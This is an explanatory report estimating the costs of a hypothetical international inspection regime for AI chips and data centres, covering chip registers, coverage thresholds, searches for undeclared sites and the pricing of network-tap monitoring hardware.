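# What an International AI Compute Inspection Regime Would Cost and Who Would Pay

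## What a compute inspection regime does and what it must pay for

An international AI compute inspection regime is a set of rules, equipment and staff that the states in an agreement, its signatories, use to check each other's use of AI chips. The inspectorate is the body that employs the inspectors and runs the checks. Compute means computing power, and an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Thousands of these chips usually sit together in a data centre, a building designed to power and cool computers. The company or agency that runs the data centre is its operator. No such regime exists, so its cost has to be estimated from engineering studies, proposed treaties and the budgets of the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants.

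The case for inspection is that states may not trust one another to keep an agreement. *AI needs trust* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a new model (training is the long computation that produces a model from data). A signatory that cannot tell whether the others are keeping to the cap has reason to assume that they are not, and to cheat as well. States might agree on other rules, such as requiring powerful models to pass certain safety tests before wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because someone has to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips. The cost of inspection therefore probably depends less on the exact rule than on how many chips it covers.

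### Why inspect the chips

Chips are easier to inspect than models, data or algorithms. A model is a file of numbers, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the methods for reading its inner workings are too weak to prove much about it to an outside party. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and developers of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, need a great many of them. The Board estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over a decade. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes smaller users.

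Very few firms can make the chips. By the Board's figure, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes other bottlenecks in the supply chain: only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle follow every new chip from manufacture to installation, which ought to be far cheaper than searching buildings around the world for it later.

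Large data centers are also conspicuous because they draw a lot of power and need large cooling plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. But a site can be visible from above without having been found. The research group Epoch AI, which searched only for large facilities using permits, company documents and satellite images, identified sites that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It did better with ownership, tracing 15.7 million chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

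Gaps of this size are one reason to build the regime around a chip register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Their other reason is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several buildings with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that the agreement forbids.

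### The regime's three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into watching the chips at declared data centres, following new chips until they reach a declared data centre, and finding chips that nobody has declared. A data centre is declared when a signatory has reported its location and chips.

The division between watching and searching matters for the budget because the tasks peak at different times. Watching continues for as long as the agreement lasts, while searching is heaviest at the start, when each signatory has just submitted its list and the others want to know what is missing from it. An inspectorate would be wise to budget for later searches too, although Koopmanschap and Barten argue that none would be needed after the first round if the tracking of new chips works. They note that thieves could more easily divert enough chips in transit if a small number sufficed for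 a violation, and a state that suspects a hidden site in the fifth year will want an inspection.

### One data centre, from declaration to routine checking

To illustrate the costs, the sample regime is a hypothetical one covering 20 million AI chips in 500 data centres, worth about $930 billion. Its average site holds 40,000 chips and is worth about $1.86 billion.

The process begins when the operator declares the site's location and chips to the government, which passes the declaration to the inspectorate. The operator pays for some clerical work, and the inspectorate pays for a register secure enough to hold what may be the most complete list of the world's AI hardware. Both expenses are small compared with those of the later steps.

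Inspectors then visit the site to check the declaration. They count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart think this low-tech method could start immediately, given access. The inspectorate pays for salaries and travel, and someone must also pay for the cameras. The operator has less visible costs, since it must assign staff to escort the inspectors and may have to halt machines. If the operator of the average site writes off its value over five years, a full day's stoppage wastes about $1 million. This figure is again an illustration and leaves out any lost customers.

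Cameras show that the chips are still there but reveal little about what they are computing. To find that out, the inspectorate needs monitoring equipment, such as power meters and network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. Retrofitting a site already in operation adds installation costs and possibly more downtime. Both sides also have to examine the devices beforehand, the operator to check that they can't be used for spying and the inspectors to check that they haven't been rigged.

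The records these devices collect may contain trade or military secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small "trusted clusters", computers that both sides have physically secured, where inspectors can analyse records without carrying secrets away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes combining monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that the parties verify together. Such a verification cluster is a second large purchase, although many sites might share one.

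Routine checking can now begin, and one method is compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip did, the inspectorate re-runs a sample of the logged jobs on the verification cluster to check the log, and the two sides then add up the hours. The average site in the sample regime has about 350 million chip-hours a year (40,000 chips times 8,760 hours). If the checked log accounts for 95% of them, the remaining 17.5 million chip-hours equal 2,000 chips running all year, which is close to the scale that worries Baker and colleagues. The same gap at all 500 sites would equal a million chips. These figures are illustrative, but each further percentage point of certainty adds to running costs because it requires more re-runs, better sensors or more people.

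A regime may use visiting inspectors, who come at intervals and check a sample, or resident inspectors, who are on site around the clock. An agreement may also impose technical limits. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of restricting data flow in and out of a group of chips so that it can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. Such a limit needs little inspection once in place, but it costs the operator money every day if it slows permitted work.

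Some costs are not tied to any particular site. Finding undeclared chips requires studying satellite images, interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers. States would do part of this through their own intelligence agencies.

### Four kinds of cost

All these bills fall under four headings, and they reach the inspectorate's accounts to very different degrees.

| Kind of cost | What belongs to it | Would it appear in the inspectorate's own budget? |
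|---|---|---|
| Equipment bought once | Cameras, meters, network taps, the verification cluster, installation | Only if the agreement makes the inspectorate the buyer |
| Yearly running costs | Pay and travel of inspectors, analysts, the chip register, repairs, electricity, the search for undeclared sites | Mostly, though national intelligence work stays outside it |
| Losses to operators | Idle chips, slower computing under technical limits, staff time, leaked secrets | No |
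| Research before the start | Designing the devices, trying to defeat them, pilot projects | Mostly no, because the spending comes before the inspectorate exists |

Purchases can't be added directly to yearly costs. Equipment that costs $1 billion and lasts five years works out to about $200 million a year, before interest. A budget that lists the whole $1 billion in the first year overstates that year's cost and understates the cost of the next four.

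The larger mistake is to treat the inspectorate's budget as the cost of the regime. The total cost to society includes all four kinds of cost, whoever pays them, but published figures often give only one part. The yearly budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, excludes what nuclear plants spend on hosting its inspectors. In the sample regime, one lost day a year at every site would cost about $510 million on the five-year write-off above, and none of that would appear in the inspectorate's accounts. A treaty could also shrink the inspectorate's budget by making operators buy the equipment, but this would save society nothing. The opposite mistake is to count the same money twice, for example by adding together the inspectors' salaries and the operator fees that cover them.

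### The political position in late 2026

By the end of 2026 there was no agreement to create an international body, despite many calls for one. In June OpenAI joined its rival Anthropic in asking for an organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, Gizmodo reported. Governments met in Geneva in July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which did not aim to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

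The closest thing to a request for inspection is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission issued on 21 September and the President of Finland published. The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The text gives no budget and does not mention chips or data centres. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) noted that the United States and China had not. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that the US government was rejecting any push to regulate the technology. That same month, President Trump gathered a number of top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels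 Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The countries that did not sign matter more to the budget than those that did. A regime without the United States and China would have fewer chips to inspect, lose two of the largest potential contributors, and leave out the rivals whose mistrust is the main reason for having inspectors. The chip supply chain was also thinly represented. Of the home states of TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers, only the Netherlands was on the original list.

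On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework he described would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, 2026). An inspectorate could grow out of such a framework, but counting and monitoring chips is a different job from testing models and needs different equipment. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall in his successor's term.

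*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a more detailed plan. It proposes an International AI Agency that would begin trial inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase, and only at the largest clusters. There is a precedent for this caution in the Cold War, when Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other ways of monitoring from outside. No state had adopted a budget for any such agency by December 2026.

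### The cost figures that exist

Published cost estimates are few and rough, and most cover only one part of the system. For research and development, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert opinion on verification through the computing hardware itself. Optimists expect it to take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is totally impossible. This work is better budgeted as a modest expense with some chance of producing nothing than as an average of the two views.

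Cankaya (2026), in *Research Note*, estimates that the upfront cost of network taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. For the average site in the sample regime, for example, that would be under $186,000. The estimate excludes inspectors and the monitoring of traffic inside the building, which is harder.

Other sources estimate development time or describe what would raise or lower costs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor attached to existing chips in less than two years, but they say the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. Harack and colleagues expect that some agreements could rely on existing hardware while others would require major investments, and they argue that research now would reduce later costs. Some public money already funds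 related work. According to the Lowy Institute, Australia has given its AI Safety Institute 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, though without an explicit mandate for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten give no price for enforcement, but they say its cost depends most on how much compute a violation requires. As that amount falls, more actors become able to commit violations, and enforcement becomes more expensive.

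## Deciding how many chips and data centres to cover

Almost every cost of inspection grows with the number of chips the regime covers, the number of sites, or both. Spending on network taps and similar equipment rises roughly with the number of chips. Travel and escort spending depends more on the number of sites, because inspectors need a flight and an escort whether a building holds 100 chips or 40,000. Negotiators therefore determine much of the cost before anyone prices equipment, when they decide which chips count, how small a cluster may go unmonitored, whether owners must gather their chips into fewer buildings, and how sure the inspectorate must be that nobody is cheating.

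### Which chips count

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. Epoch AI therefore converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 and an older Google TPU v5e as 0.2.

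Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", taken from Epoch AI, is also in H100-equivalents, although they call them simply chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips happens to be similar, since the units in Epoch AI's sales table, from 2022 to early in the last quarter of 2025, add up to about 20.7 million chips with the combined capacity of 18.1 million H100s.

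That match won't last, because newer chips are much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. At that ratio, inspectors would have to tag and count only 8 million devices to cover 20 million H100-equivalents. If the devices were all TPU v5es, inspectors would have to tag and count 100 million. It makes sense for an agreement to set its limits in H100-equivalents, but whoever budgets for labels, cameras and cables also needs to know the number of devices.

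Negotiators also have to separate AI chips from other chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) find no clear line between the two in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. Their draft covers any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI, once enough of them are together. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. That keeps the register short, but they expect these cards to become more useful to a violator as hardware gets faster and training methods need less data traffic between machines.

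The choice of countries matters as much as the choice of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two countries alone could therefore cover about four fifths of the world's stock.

### How small a cluster may go unmonitored

Scher and colleagues would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. They derive this threshold from their proposed limits on training runs, whose size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Their agreement would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach the approval limit and two years to reach the ban. Few individuals own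 that much hardware, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because smaller clusters are harder to find, although they allow that the limit might have to fall to 8.

The limit is low enough that a single server with eight B200s exceeds it, although 16 H100s would fill two ordinary eight-chip servers. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison have higher thresholds. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would license clusters from 10¹⁷ operations per second (roughly 100 H100s), and Anthony Aguirre would start at 10¹⁸ (roughly 1,000).

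The number of sites covered rises sharply as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who counted data centres of every kind and probably missed many in China and inside private companies.

| Smallest site covered, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centres of that size or larger | What an observer outside could see |
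|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | About 0.016 megawatts | No estimate | Nothing |

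Most of these buildings hold no AI chips, but someone has to check. The small sites that do hold them add little compute. Suppose the sample regime added 10,000 sites of 100 chips each to its 500 large ones. It would cover 5% more chips but 21 times as many sites. If inspectors visited only a random sample, the regime would not need 21 times the staff, but every site would add to the register, the paperwork and the disputes.

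Critics could argue that a limit of 16 chips is far too low. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run known at the time, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about 2,000 years to do that much computation, or 1,000 with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Since runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, critics could propose a limit of 64 chips instead. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, 64 chips would still need about fifty years to match Grok 4.

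The proposed ban, however, begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run, and 64 chips could reach that in about six months. Scher and colleagues set the ban that low on purpose, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the objection's tenfold allowance would last about two years. But they would also ban the research that produces such gains, and if that ban worked well, a 64-chip limit would be much easier to justify. The choice between 16 and 64 chips probably affects the budget less than the choice between either of them and 10,000, because outside observers can't see clusters of either size, though nobody has counted the clusters in between.

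Any threshold is also likely to fall. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to drop to about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four to give the same protection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limits regularly, lowering them whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body could change the size of a covered cluster immediately in an emergency, but the governing council would have to approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. The council also adopts the budget, so an inspectorate could become responsible for thousands of new sites months before it received any money for them, and would need a reserve.

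### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor every chip at a declared site however low the threshold is, and they can track new chips starting from a few factories. But to find hidden chips, they have to locate undeclared buildings, which are harder to detect the smaller they are.

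The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection is thin. It comes mainly from a test of one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. The physical reasoning for the limit is stronger. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and in the United States just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

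A state that wants to hide a site can also generate its own power and disguise the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper limit for hidden chips is about a million, the number that may remain unaccounted for once researchers have traced the known owners. In the sample regime that would be 5% of the stock, or the contents of 25 average sites. Smuggling is one way to build a hidden stock. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

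No published estimate gives a price for the search, but a rough calculation shows how fast the cost could rise as the power threshold falls. Suppose an analyst costs $200,000 a year, including all expenses, and works 1,800 hours. Checking 2,000 candidates above 10 megawatts for 20 hours each would take 22 analyst-years and cost about $4.4 million. At 0.1 megawatts, the candidates include ordinary commercial buildings with refrigeration or telecom equipment, and the United States alone has millions of those. Spending one hour on each of 2 million buildings would take about 1,100 analyst-years and cost about $220 million. It would also resolve few cases, because an hour with satellite images reveals nothing about a building that looks like its neighbours. These illustrative figures exclude the satellites and agents that governments already pay for.

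Below 10 megawatts, the search would rely on domestic authorities instead of satellites. Scher and colleagues would have each state require owners to report their clusters, check distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres, while international inspectors observe. They expect this to uncover the large sites within days or weeks. They think finding clusters of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The method depends on the state's honesty. It would probably catch a company hiding chips from its own government, but a government hiding chips from its rivals would be investigating itself. Detecting that would require foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections, whose cost is hard to cap in advance.

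### Gathering chips into fewer sites

Another way to limit the number of sites is to move the chips into fewer buildings. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, which might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to merge some.

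Moving chips saves inspection costs but creates others, because the receiving buildings need space, power and cooling. Epoch AI's table lists an H100 at $25,000, and the sample regime allows $46,500 per chip, including the building and everything else. The $21,500 difference is an upper bound on the cost of rehousing one chip, since the servers and cables could move too. The bound is $2.15 million for a site of 100 chips and about $366,000 for a site of 17 chips, just over the proposed limit. Moving saves money only if monitoring the chips where they are would cost more than rehousing them over the life of the agreement. A visit costs about the same at either site, so the case for moving is strongest for the smallest clusters. These figures are again illustrative and exclude compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use eminent domain, its power to take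 private property in return for payment.

Concentrated ownership should help, because five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute and orders to a few firms could move much of it. The rest belongs to at least dozens of smaller cloud providers, and to national projects, laboratories and ordinary businesses. These owners are the most likely to have small clusters that would need to be moved.

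Concentrating chips would also make it easier for the other parties to disable them if a state broke the agreement, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. A signatory may well see this as a reason to refuse, or to ask for something in return. The alternative is security hardware that lets inspectors monitor scattered chips remotely, but Scher and colleagues think it needs another two to five years of development.

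### How strong the assurance must be

The cheapest proposals rely on company records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The verified reports are meant to let companies prove that they are slowing down, for example by capping the share of compute they spend on making models more capable.

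Under the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the company logs every job with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used and, where relevant, the model and data. It converts the hours to a common unit, and AI tools and people sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as harmless. An auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat this basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but they argue that with further measures auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even against companies under strong pressure to cheat.

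An error of 6% may be acceptable for a rule that limits the share of compute a company uses for research. If the company had to cut that share from 66% to 20%, as in an example by Dean and Larsen, auditors could still tell that it had made a large cut. But across 20 million chips, a 6% error equals the work of 1.2 million chips, and the draft treaty would allow no unmonitored cluster of more than 16. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring hardware exists. Auditing logs should cost far less per chip, because it needs few devices and few visits.

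Coverage is the bigger gap. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an analysis published by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Auditing only those companies would leave the equivalent of more than 10 million H100s unchecked. Lifland accepts that auditors must also rule out hidden compute, since a company could do forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see. Disclosures therefore don't remove the need for a chip register or some kind of search. They look like a good way to start among companies under one government, but rival governments would probably want to send their own people to the site.

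### The sample regime and its weakest assumptions

The sample regime falls between these extremes. It covers 20 million H100-equivalent chips, and at about one kilowatt per chip its average site draws 40 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect it easily. The regime's total value is based on a price of $46,500 per chip, including the building. That price assumes that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion for 200,000 H100-equivalents. Any total based on these numbers is illustrative.

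The number of sites is the weakest assumption, because nobody has published a count of the world's AI data centres. The assumed figure of 500 falls within the range of 335 to 1,325 for data centres above 10 megawatts, but that range includes many with no AI chips. The sample regime also places every chip at a large site, as if small clusters had already moved or did not exist. If there were 1,000 sites, costs that depend on the number of sites would roughly double, while costs that depend on the number of chips would barely change.

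Sites also vary widely around the average. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 17 times that of the average site. Ten sites of that size would hold 7 million of the 20 million chips, leaving the other 490 with about 26,500 each on average. Inspectors might be based at the largest sites and only visit the rest.

The chip count is better supported, but it dates from the end of 2025 and counts chips sold, some of which take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Since 2024, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that held through 2026, buyers added some 33 million more, and the world's stock now exceeds 50 million. The sample regime would then cover less than half of it. Covering the whole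 stock would more than double every cost that scales with computing capacity, and the budget would have to allow for further growth each year.

The price per chip is the firmest of the three assumptions. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which is within 8% of the assumed figure. Newer chips may lower the price, since a $37,000 B200 works out to under $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the chip alone. An error in this price would change only the costs that depend on the hardware's value, such as the loss from a day of idle machines.

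## Pricing the monitoring equipment and the computers that check its records

Most published prices for monitoring equipment are for network taps, and most of those come from one researcher, Cankaya. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the source of the 0.01% figure for taps at the edge of a data centre, calculates each price from a list of parts for a known type of site. This makes the calculations easy to check, and one or two of them need correcting. The prices cover only parts, so buyers would also have to pay for installation, spare units and the physical protection of the equipment.

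### How a network tap works

A tap on optical fibre can copy the traffic without any electronics. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass together, diverts 5% or 10% of the light into another fibre and lets the rest continue as before. A receiver turns the diverted light back into bits. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture, then records the time and computes a hash of the contents, which serves as the fingerprint. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

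The inspectorate receives only the hashes and times, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspectorate can pick a hash and require the operator to load the corresponding data into a verification cluster, which computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the data are the same as those that crossed the cable, and the cluster can then check what the chips were doing.

An operator will want proof that the tap sends out nothing but hashes. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable lets the operator see everything the inspectorate sees and recompute every hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole device designed on this principle. This keeps the price down because the two sides can use commercial parts instead of developing a chip that both trust. Such parts are already in use. Deutsche Börse,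 the German stock exchange operator, monitors its Frankfurt network with 60 tapping devices, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). Cankaya puts the hardware for a tap at less than $10,000 a unit.

The parties also have to agree how much data each hash covers, because smaller pieces cost more to store hashes for but less to check. If the tap hashes every network packet separately, inspectors can check very small pieces of work, but a site with 100,000 chips could generate up to 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year. One hash a month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

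### Boundary taps

A boundary tap sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya starts from a single pod, a group of 256 H100s wired together. A pod serving a language model to customers at full capacity would produce about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Chat services often send each token in its own package of about 250 bytes, so the pod would send out 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits. A site with 200,000 chips has just under 800 pods and would send about 600 gigabits a second.

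Data centres also carry other traffic, so Cankaya multiplies this figure by 100, to 60,000 gigabits a second. Each FPGA handles 400 gigabits a second, so the site needs 150 FPGAs. A boundary tap takes the traffic in and sends it on, so each FPGA needs two transceivers, the modules that convert light into electrical signals and back.

- 300 transceivers at $450 each cost $135,000.
- 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each cost $750,000.

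Parts for the taps at Colossus 1, which uses pods of this type, would cost $885,000. The site cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01%. The average site in the sample regime has a fifth as many chips and would need about $177,000 worth of parts.

The traffic estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. Cankaya's starting figure is the minimum that a fully busy site would send, and the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre is not public. Image generation could also raise the total. In Cankaya's own tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model, although the packaging around each token offsets much of the difference. But the parts cost so little that even a large error would hardly matter. If traffic were ten times higher than the inflated figure, they would cost $8.85 million, or 0.1% of the cost of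 the site. If traffic were as low as the starting figure, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, and installing them would probably cost more than buying them.

Reliability is a better reason to budget more. All of a pod's external traffic passes through the boundary tap, so a fault in the tap cuts off the pod's revenue, which Cankaya estimates at about $100,000 a day for a busy pod. Operators will want a spare for every unit, which doubles the bill for a site like Colossus 1 to about $1.8 million, still only 0.02%.

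### Internal taps between chips

Traffic inside the building is far heavier, because pods training one model together constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model. A pod of the Colossus 1 type costs about $12 million, including its share of the building. In Cankaya's example, it has 256 fibre links to other pods, with a combined capacity of 204,800 gigabits a second. That is more than three times the inflated boundary traffic of the whole 200,000-chip site.

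Nobody could store all of this, so Cankaya proposes making every link available for recording but recording only a small sample. A splitter on each link sends part of the light to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder. A sample of 0.01% comes to about 20 gigabits a second, which a single FPGA can handle. The FPGA costs $5,000. Cankaya guesses that the switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000, scaling up from the $5,000 retail price of a 64-port model. With splitters, joints and possibly an amplifier for the weak signal, the total is about $25,000, or 0.2% of the pod's price.

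Such a small sample can still be useful because the operator cannot predict which link the switch will pick, and because each block of numbers that pods exchange is very large and practically unique to the computation that produced it. The verification cluster re-runs the relevant part of the declared job and compares the result with the recorded block.

Tapping inside the pod costs more because many operators save money there by using multimode fibre, whose links have almost no light to spare for a splitter. Links between pods generally use single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and loses little light. No suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that the multimode links use, so the operator would have to replace the transceivers and the fibre. Cankaya counts 512 new single-mode transceivers per pod and prices a module containing two at $585, so the transceivers would cost about $150,000.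 Adding the $25,000 tap gives $175,000, or about 1.5% of the pod's price, which matches the top of Cankaya's range for internal taps.

Cankaya estimates that ordering single-mode fibre at the start adds about 0.1% to the cost of a data centre, while replacing all the fibre later adds about 1%. At the average site in the sample regime, that is $1.9 million instead of $19 million. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so a large share of the chips a future regime would monitor are probably not installed yet. Governments could ask for single-mode fibre in new data centres years before they agree on anything else, and the industry is moving that way for its own reasons.

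Copper links are harder to tap than fibre. Inside a rack, where distances are short, chips usually exchange data as electrical signals over copper wires, and a tap can't passively split those. It would have to read the signal electronically and send it on, and current devices that do this add about 60 billionths of a second at each step. Alternatively, the maker of the rack's switch chips could build in a monitoring port, which would require new chips and the maker's cooperation. Cankaya gives no price for either approach but expects both to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Nvidia already sells racks in which copper connects 72 chips, and it plans one with 576. As more of the traffic stays inside the rack, taps on the fibre outside will reveal less for the same money, and the regime will depend more on boundary and storage taps.

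Splitters also have a running cost that these sums don't include, because each one dims a working link. Using data Meta has published on its own data centres, Cankaya concludes that even a splitter taking 10% of the light would measurably increase link failures, and one failed link can interrupt a training run. The operator would bear the cost of the interruption.

### Taps on storage links

Tapping the links between chips and storage shows which models a pod loads, which data it reads and when it saves its progress. Cankaya prices this at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost in the main text of the research note, but at 0.6% to 0.75% in an appendix.

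The appendix has enough detail to explain the difference. One pod's storage links could carry 25,600 gigabits a second, but they are idle most of the time, and records from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest average use of around 6%. If several pods share equipment, 3,000 gigabits a second per pod should be enough. Cankaya budgets $15,000 to $30,000 for three to six FPGAs to handle this, plus $20,000 for simple optical receivers or $30,000 for standard transceivers. The total is $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% of a $12 million pod, as in the main text.

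Where the storage links lack single-mode fibre, the operator must also replace transceivers, which costs about $40,000. With the cheaper receivers, this brings the total to $75,000 to $90,000, almost exactly the appendix's range. The appendix gives that range for sites that need no replacement, but its costs add up to that range only if replacement is included. With standard transceivers, the upper end is $100,000, or 0.8%.

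The lower range may be slightly optimistic. It assumes that each FPGA handles 500 to 1,000 gigabits a second, whereas the boundary estimate assumed only 400. At 400 gigabits a second, a pod needs eight FPGAs, and its storage tap costs 0.5% to 0.6% before any replacement. The estimate also assumes that operators won't run all their storage links at full capacity at once, which Cankaya considers a minor scheduling constraint.

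### Whether manufacturers could supply the parts

These prices assume large orders, and the orders for some parts would exceed what the industry makes. Cankaya's worldwide totals fit a stock of about 100 million chips, not the 15 million given in the text, so starting from the parts list for one pod is safer. The sample regime has about 78,000 pods.

Each pod would need one optical switch for its internal tap. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and a market forecast that Cankaya cites puts output at just over 50,000 a year by 2029. At the 2029 rate, the sample regime would take the industry's entire output for more than a year and a half. If every pod also needed new transceivers for its internal and storage taps, the regime would need 50 million of them. The industry shipped somewhat more than 20 million of comparable speed in 2024, although output is growing fast.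 Boundary taps for the whole regime would need only 30,000 transceivers and 15,000 FPGAs.

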